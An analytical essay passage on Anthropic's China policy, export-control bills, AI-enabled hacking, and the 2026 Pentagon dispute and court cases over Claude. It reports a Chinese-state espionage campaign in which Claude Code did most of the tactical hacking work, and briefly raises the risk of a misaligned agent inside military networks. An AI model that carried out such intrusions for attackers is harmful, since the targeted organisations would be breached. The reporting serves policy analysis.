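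The claim about dependence has looked weaker since Washington began offering the H200. Reuters cited a July report that Chinese officials would let companies buy limited quantities for training models, and wanted them to favor Chinese processors for running the models. Much as Chhabra had described, China is buying what it can't yet make while protecting the market for what it can. Defending the sales, Nvidia spokesman John Rizzo told the Times that China's armed forces had no good reason to rely on American chips, and that Beijing was limiting H200 imports in favor of domestic chips. If so, the sales aren't creating much dependence. Supporters of sales could fairly answer that Beijing had already learned from years of controls not to rely on American suppliers, so the offer came too late to test the claim properly.

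Anthropic gains commercially if its Chinese rivals are weaker, particularly those that give away models similar to the ones it sells. This is a good reason to check the figures that Chhabra and the company used, which do tend to favor their case. But commercial interest doesn't fully explain their position. OpenAI and Google would also benefit from weaker Chinese competitors, yet both belong to a trade association that opposes the new chip bills. Anthropic's ownership rule, whatever it cost the company, also turned away paying customers.

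### How far behind Chinese models are

Sebastian Raschka, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), calculated from benchmark scores that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models on December 3, 2026. In October, the research group Epoch AI estimated a longer lag of six to seven months in cybersecurity, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026). Neither figure covers unreleased models, and Anthropic says Chinese labs are increasingly keeping their best models closed.

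Clark's figures from 2025 allow a rough comparison. Anthropic's testers judged that DeepSeek's R1 model cut the American lead from 18 months to six in January 2025, and that an updated version was still about six months behind in May. Although the methods differ, the American lead has clearly not become as large as Chhabra wants, even though American companies produce dozens of times as much compute.

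That counts against the controls as Washington has enforced them. It is weaker evidence on whether stricter ones would work, because distillation, smuggling and rented chips all help Chinese developers keep up. Distillation in particular could explain a short, steady lag, since a developer can copy a rival's model soon after its release but not before. If distillation is the main reason the gap is small, tighter chip controls alone won't widen it much, and limits on access to models matter more than their third place in Chhabra's list suggests. Anthropic replies that distillation takes compute too, so fewer chips would also mean less distillation. Compute also limits how many copies of a model a country can run at once, which gives the United States an advantage that benchmark scores don't measure.

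This explanation is a little too convenient, though, because Anthropic can credit the controls if the gap widens and blame the loopholes if it doesn't. A fair test would be to close the main loopholes and see whether Chinese models fall further behind over the next year or two.

### Anthropic's campaign and Congress

Anthropic asked for roughly that in its May 2026 paper, which said that acting now against evasion of the chip controls and against distillation could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. The Decoder noted that the paper came out during President Trump's visit to China. *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, published in the ChinAI newsletter, accused the company of holding its beliefs like religious doctrine and refusing to consider contrary evidence. That charge is too strong, at least on indigenization. The paper addresses the objection that controls push China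 to make its own chips, answering that Beijing was investing heavily in chips years before the controls began. It also quotes a Chinese cloud executive who dismissed the idea that importing American chips would slow self-sufficiency.

In September Anthropic left the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a Washington trade association whose members include Nvidia, Google and OpenAI. Curi (2026) reported in *Anthropic breaks from major tech group over chips* that ITI had urged lawmakers to strip three export control bills from the annual defense bill. Anthropic supports all three. ITI said its members agreed that the bills "undermine the American tech stack" and would hurt American companies in world markets.

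The bills cover much of what Chhabra had asked the Senate for:

- The AI OVERWATCH Act would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, address remote access to advanced chips in overseas data centers, and give Congress 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips.
- The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking equipment and give allies 150 days to align their own controls. Negotiators softened the servicing rule, so companies such as ASML would need American permission to service restricted tools in China instead of facing an outright ban.
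- The Chip Security Act would require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips shipped abroad.

The bills' prospects improved sharply in the autumn. Nash (2026), in *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties*, described a federal investigation into rerouted chips and a bipartisan push for tighter limits. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) linked the improvement to a national security scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. On December 3, Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, signaled his support, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal reported that Scott's approval was the last one needed to attach the bills to the defense package, which Congress had yet to pass.

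If the Blackwell ban took effect around the start of 2027, the 18 months would end in mid-2028, a few months before the end of the three years Chhabra gave in September 2025. H200 sales would still be decided case by case.

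## AI risk and the government's use of AI

Chhabra wants a large lead over China partly because he thinks powerful AI is dangerous in the wrong hands. Nearly all the dangers he describes involve someone misusing a model or depending on a Chinese one, and he talks most about hacking.

### Hacking with an American model

In September 2025 Anthropic detected and disrupted a spying campaign in which hackers used its coding tool, Claude Code, against about 30 organizations around the world. The targets included technology companies, financial institutions, manufacturers and government agencies. Chhabra told the Senate subcommittee that Anthropic had high confidence the hackers were working for the Chinese state, and called it the first documented espionage campaign orchestrated by an AI. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work and that people stepped in only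 for strategic decisions. At the peak the model made thousands of requests, often several a second.

These figures come from Anthropic's investigation of its own product, which outsiders can't easily repeat. Chhabra gave the number of organizations targeted but not the number breached, so the figures don't show how much damage was done. The percentage also depends on what counts as a tactical step. If each small request counts, a model that sends thousands of them will account for most of the steps even if people made every important decision.

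In the ChinaTalk interview, recorded the same month, Chhabra had already described a company demonstration of what it would cost to repeat the breach of Equifax, a large American credit bureau. He put the cost at well under fifty cents' worth of tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for, and said that trying it worldwide would probably cost less than $10,000, which would pay for 20,000 attempts at fifty cents each. The estimate leaves out the hackers' other costs, but it shows why he expects many more people to be able to mount serious attacks.

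His answer is "better AI for defense", which means getting the best models to American and allied defenders. On a July 2025 panel, transcribed in Aspen Security Forum's *Cracking the Code* (2025), he added that AI companies should tell the government what their safeguards teams see adversaries trying to do. Both ideas are sensible, though Anthropic sells the kind of models the first one calls for. That idea works only if defenders adopt the tools and fix the problems they find, and Chhabra himself complains that the government adopts AI too slowly.

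The campaign is better evidence for monitoring who uses frontier models than for his argument about restricting chips. The hackers used an American model, so tighter chip controls wouldn't have stopped them, and Anthropic's ban on use from China evidently didn't either. Anthropic could catch them because they were working through its service. If they had run an open-weight model on their own computers, no American company would have been able to notice. The campaign does, however, suggest what Chinese intelligence services would do with an equally strong model of their own.

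### Nuclear weapons and Chinese models

Chhabra's other example of misuse involves nuclear weapons. In August 2025 Anthropic announced that it had worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the federal agency responsible for the nuclear stockpile, on classifiers, which are programs that here separate dangerous nuclear questions from harmless ones. Schneider asked about someone using AI to pull "the equivalent of a nuclear weapon out of a hat", and Chhabra replied that the classifiers were meant to prevent that. He said Anthropic was discussing them through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and hoped other developers would adopt similar safeguards.

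A company can't easily build this kind of safeguard alone, because much of the knowledge needed to tell a worrying question from an ordinary physics question is secret. The government therefore has to contribute expertise. Chhabra didn't ask it to make the safeguard compulsory, so developers could still choose not to use one.

He took the same voluntary approach in the last of his four recommendations to the Senate, a framework for "trusted AI". The United States and its allies would agree on standards for developing and releasing models. As a first step, they would urge frontier developers to test models before release and publish system cards, which report a model's test results and known risks. Governments and companies could then compare models and coordinate to reduce the risks.

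The proposal is also a way of competing with China. Chhabra modeled it on the Clean Network, the first Trump administration's campaign for trusted telecommunications suppliers. He listed the risks of models under the Chinese Communist Party's control: data security, privacy, censorship, political bias and misalignment, meaning behavior that a model's developers or users did not intend. He said leading Chinese labs do not normally publish details of their misalignment tests or their safeguards against helping with biological or cyber attacks. He expected the framework to strengthen allied customers' preference for American models. The competitive aim doesn't make the standards bad, and a Chinese developer could meet them by publishing more. But a framework that starts from a list of Chinese faults would give Chinese developers little reason to join.

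Chhabra saw similar risks in AI companions and biotechnology. Schneider worried about AI companions, chatbots that people treat as friends or partners, and said that 30 percent of those in America came from companies headquartered in China. Chhabra shared the concern, which he saw as an extension of China's ability to manipulate information, and linked it to Anthropic's ownership rule. On biotechnology, he worried mainly that the United States would come to depend on China for drug development, clinical testing and manufacturing. He wanted simpler regulation and more investment in research.

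Chhabra says very little about the possibility that people could lose control of an American model. His Senate testimony mentions misalignment only in connection with Chinese models and labs, and he said little or nothing about misalignment in American models in the ChinaTalk interview or on the Aspen panel. This probably reflects his job more than his beliefs, since his audiences had come to hear about national security and other people at Anthropic work on alignment. It is still a real omission, because he wants the armed forces to use AI agents, which are models that act through software tools instead of just answering questions, and an agent that misbehaves inside a military network is a security problem whichever country made it.

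### How Chhabra wants the government to use AI

Chhabra told the Aspen audience that the country risks a "strategic surprise" if the armed forces are slow to adopt AI. He said adoption moves fastest when a combatant commander (an officer in charge of American forces in a region or type of mission) starts using a model and then orders everyone else to use it for particular missions and exercises.

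Chhabra said that using AI as a chatbot is a start, but that organizations will gain more by redesigning how they carry out their missions. He agreed with Andrew Marshall, the Pentagon strategist whom Schneider quoted, that advantage comes from finding new ways to operate and organize. He compared the problem to the one facing corporate technology chiefs, who have to use AI within today's processes while working out what should replace them. Without the daily competition that companies face, a military may not find out that it has fallen behind until a war.

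His few examples of a redesigned mission included the Energy Department's national laboratories, whose decades of experimental data might support a new platform for scientific discovery, and a team of agents operating in cyberspace. He admitted that the use of agents in warfare was "under conceptualized" and said AI companies and the Defense Department needed to work on it together. Katrina Mulligan, who represented OpenAI on the same panel, was more cautious. Asked about the battlefield, she advised starting elsewhere, such as in military health care, and said OpenAI was not "in the business of doing right now" either mass surveillance or taking people out of critical decisions. Chhabra didn't discuss either subject.

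Chhabra told ChinaTalk that doctrine and planning need to come from the government. He thinks companies should show officials where the technology is heading and how early private users are applying it, and that they can test the government's ideas when it invites them to.

The division is harder to keep in practice. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave contracts to Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and others. Chhabra said the initial contract mostly bought the companies' time and expertise to work out what the technology could do, and he thought there was no other way to begin. He also praised Detachment 201, an Army unit that brings in technology specialists as lieutenant colonels to help define what the Army needs. A company that explains what is possible, helps define the requirements and then sells the product has a good deal of influence over military doctrine, even if officers still write it.

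Competition among suppliers would limit that influence. Chhabra urged the senators to give the military and intelligence agencies the best products from all the American frontier labs, and said the country had learned "the hard way" what happens when other parts of the defense industry lack enough competition. He also thinks frontier labs have a responsibility to help prepare the defense industrial base by working with newer defense firms that already use AI and want to increase production.

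### The break with the Pentagon

Relations between Anthropic and the Pentagon were already worsening around the time of Chhabra's Senate testimony. In early December 2025, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, asked Amodei about a hypothetical missile attack on the United States that Claude could help stop. Amodei's answer outraged Michael, according to *Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026). After American forces captured Nicolás Maduro in Venezuela in January, Anthropic asked Palantir, a defense software company, whether Claude had been used in the raid. Anthropic called the question routine, but Michael took it as a warning. Fortune (2026) reported his fear that troops would be put at risk if "this software went down" or a guardrail refused a request during the next operation.

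That January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but kept prohibitions on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On February 24, Hegseth gave Amodei three days to drop them.

Chhabra has no known public statements on this dispute or on the export controls that followed in June, although his team took part in the negotiations. He is not among the speakers that Aspen Security Forum's *What's Next* (2026) lists for the AI session of its 2026 forum in Aspen. Amodei has publicly stated the company's reasons.

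Amodei refused on February 26. In his *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), which uses the administration's name for the Defense Department, he stressed that Anthropic had been the first frontier company to put its models on the government's classified networks. According to Axios' *Anthropic vs. White House puts $60 billion at risk* (2026), he argued that AI was not yet good enough for fully autonomous weapons and that the law had not caught up with the surveillance AI makes possible.

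A promise to obey the law didn't resolve Anthropic's concern about surveillance because the government can legally buy much of what data brokers sell about Americans, and AI could combine it into detailed profiles of a great many people. The Decoder, citing a New York Times account, reported that Anthropic wanted a binding guarantee that unclassified commercial data on Americans would be off-limits, and that the Pentagon refused.

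The Pentagon's case was partly about Claude's reliability and partly about who decides how the military uses it. The Bridge Chronicle's *Pentagon CTO Warns Anthropic's Claude AI Could 'Pollute' US Military Supply Chain* reports Michael's objection that Claude's "constitution", the document that sets out the values Anthropic trains it to have, carried a "different policy preference" that could affect weapons and equipment made with Claude's help. A military has good reason to avoid a tool that might refuse an order and to resist letting a supplier choose among its lawful missions.

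Chhabra's published views partly support each side. If doctrine has to come from the government, a supplier that rules out a whole class of weapon limits that doctrine. But he also told the Senate that an American lead would be an opportunity to build individual rights and due process into AI, which is close to what Anthropic was asking for on surveillance. He never said what should happen when a lawful mission requires a use the supplier prohibits.

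### The designation and the courts

On February 27, shortly before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. After it passed, Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk. Within hours, the United States and Israel began bombing Iran with the help of Anthropic's tools. Kat Duffy of the Council on Foreign Relations noted the timing and said Hegseth's statement was so broad that it looked like an attempt to destroy the company. OpenAI soon announced its own Pentagon deal and said it had secured all the safety terms Anthropic wanted.

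Hegseth made the formal finding on March 3, and three days later the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of the later court opinion, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Amodei replied in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026) that the designation covered only work done directly under Pentagon contracts and that the company would sue.

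Some of the Pentagon's conduct is hard to reconcile with an urgent threat. On March 4, the day Anthropic received the notice, Michael wrote to the company that they were "very close here" to agreeing on language, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Officials cited in the same report thought Anthropic was a big reason the United States was probably six to twelve months ahead of China in using AI for defense. The Pentagon could answer that an agreement would have removed the risk, and that it couldn't immediately drop a tool it relied on. Even so, the designation looks more like pressure in a contract dispute than a response to suspected sabotage.

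Two courts have reached different results. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin blocked the wider campaign against Anthropic, including the order for federal agencies to cut ties, but left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*). She found that the government wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic" and had no articulable basis to believe that the company would sabotage its model.

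On September 25, the D.C. Circuit appeals court voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude under a 2018 law on the security of government purchasing. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that the majority thought Claude's built-in restrictions and the unresolved dispute could make it unreliable in military operations. The court also rejected Anthropic's free speech and due process claims. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law doesn't treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply-chain risk. Lin's ruling on a parallel designation remained in effect.

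On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, argued that the panel had relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's words pointed to a different kind of threat. Former CIA director Leon Panetta and other former security officials supported the request, according to Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*. On November 20, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, wrote that the full court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court appears not to have decided on the request by early December.

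The Pentagon has meanwhile expanded its work with OpenAI, Google and xAI. By September 10 it had moved about 90 percent of its classified AI work away from Anthropic, according to *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (Constantin, 2026). It stopped using the company's products altogether in early October, later than planned because so many systems contained Claude, according to a Korean-language iNews24 report that cites the BBC (Jeong Seung-pil, 2026).

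Chhabra's advice to keep several competing suppliers thus made it easier for the Pentagon to do without Anthropic. He had also told the Aspen panel that it was fine for developers to train their models differently as long as customers knew what they were getting and could choose. Lin's ruling is close to that view because it allows the Pentagon to choose another supplier but not to punish the one it rejected.

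### Export controls on Anthropic's own models

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls, which Chhabra had spent years directing at China, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The models returned on July 1, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Combs (2026) reported in *Is Trump using national security as excuse to punish Anthropic?* that the restrictions surprised analysts and technology experts.

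A week after the order, Trump met Amodei at the G7 summit and then told Axios that Anthropic had "behaved very responsibly". He no longer considered the company a national security threat, according to *Trump says he no longer views Anthropic as a national security threat* (Constantin, 2026). But the Pentagon kept its designation and continued to defend it in court.

Chhabra had asked Congress and the administration to consider keeping frontier models from companies headquartered in China. That would also require the government to control access to models, as it already controls chip shipments. The June order went further, taking the models away from Anthropic's American customers too. It also went beyond his trusted AI framework, which relies on developers to test their models and publish the results voluntarily. Under that framework, Anthropic would have decided for itself whether Fable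 5 and Mythos 5 were ready for release, but the Commerce Department overrode that decision for almost three weeks.
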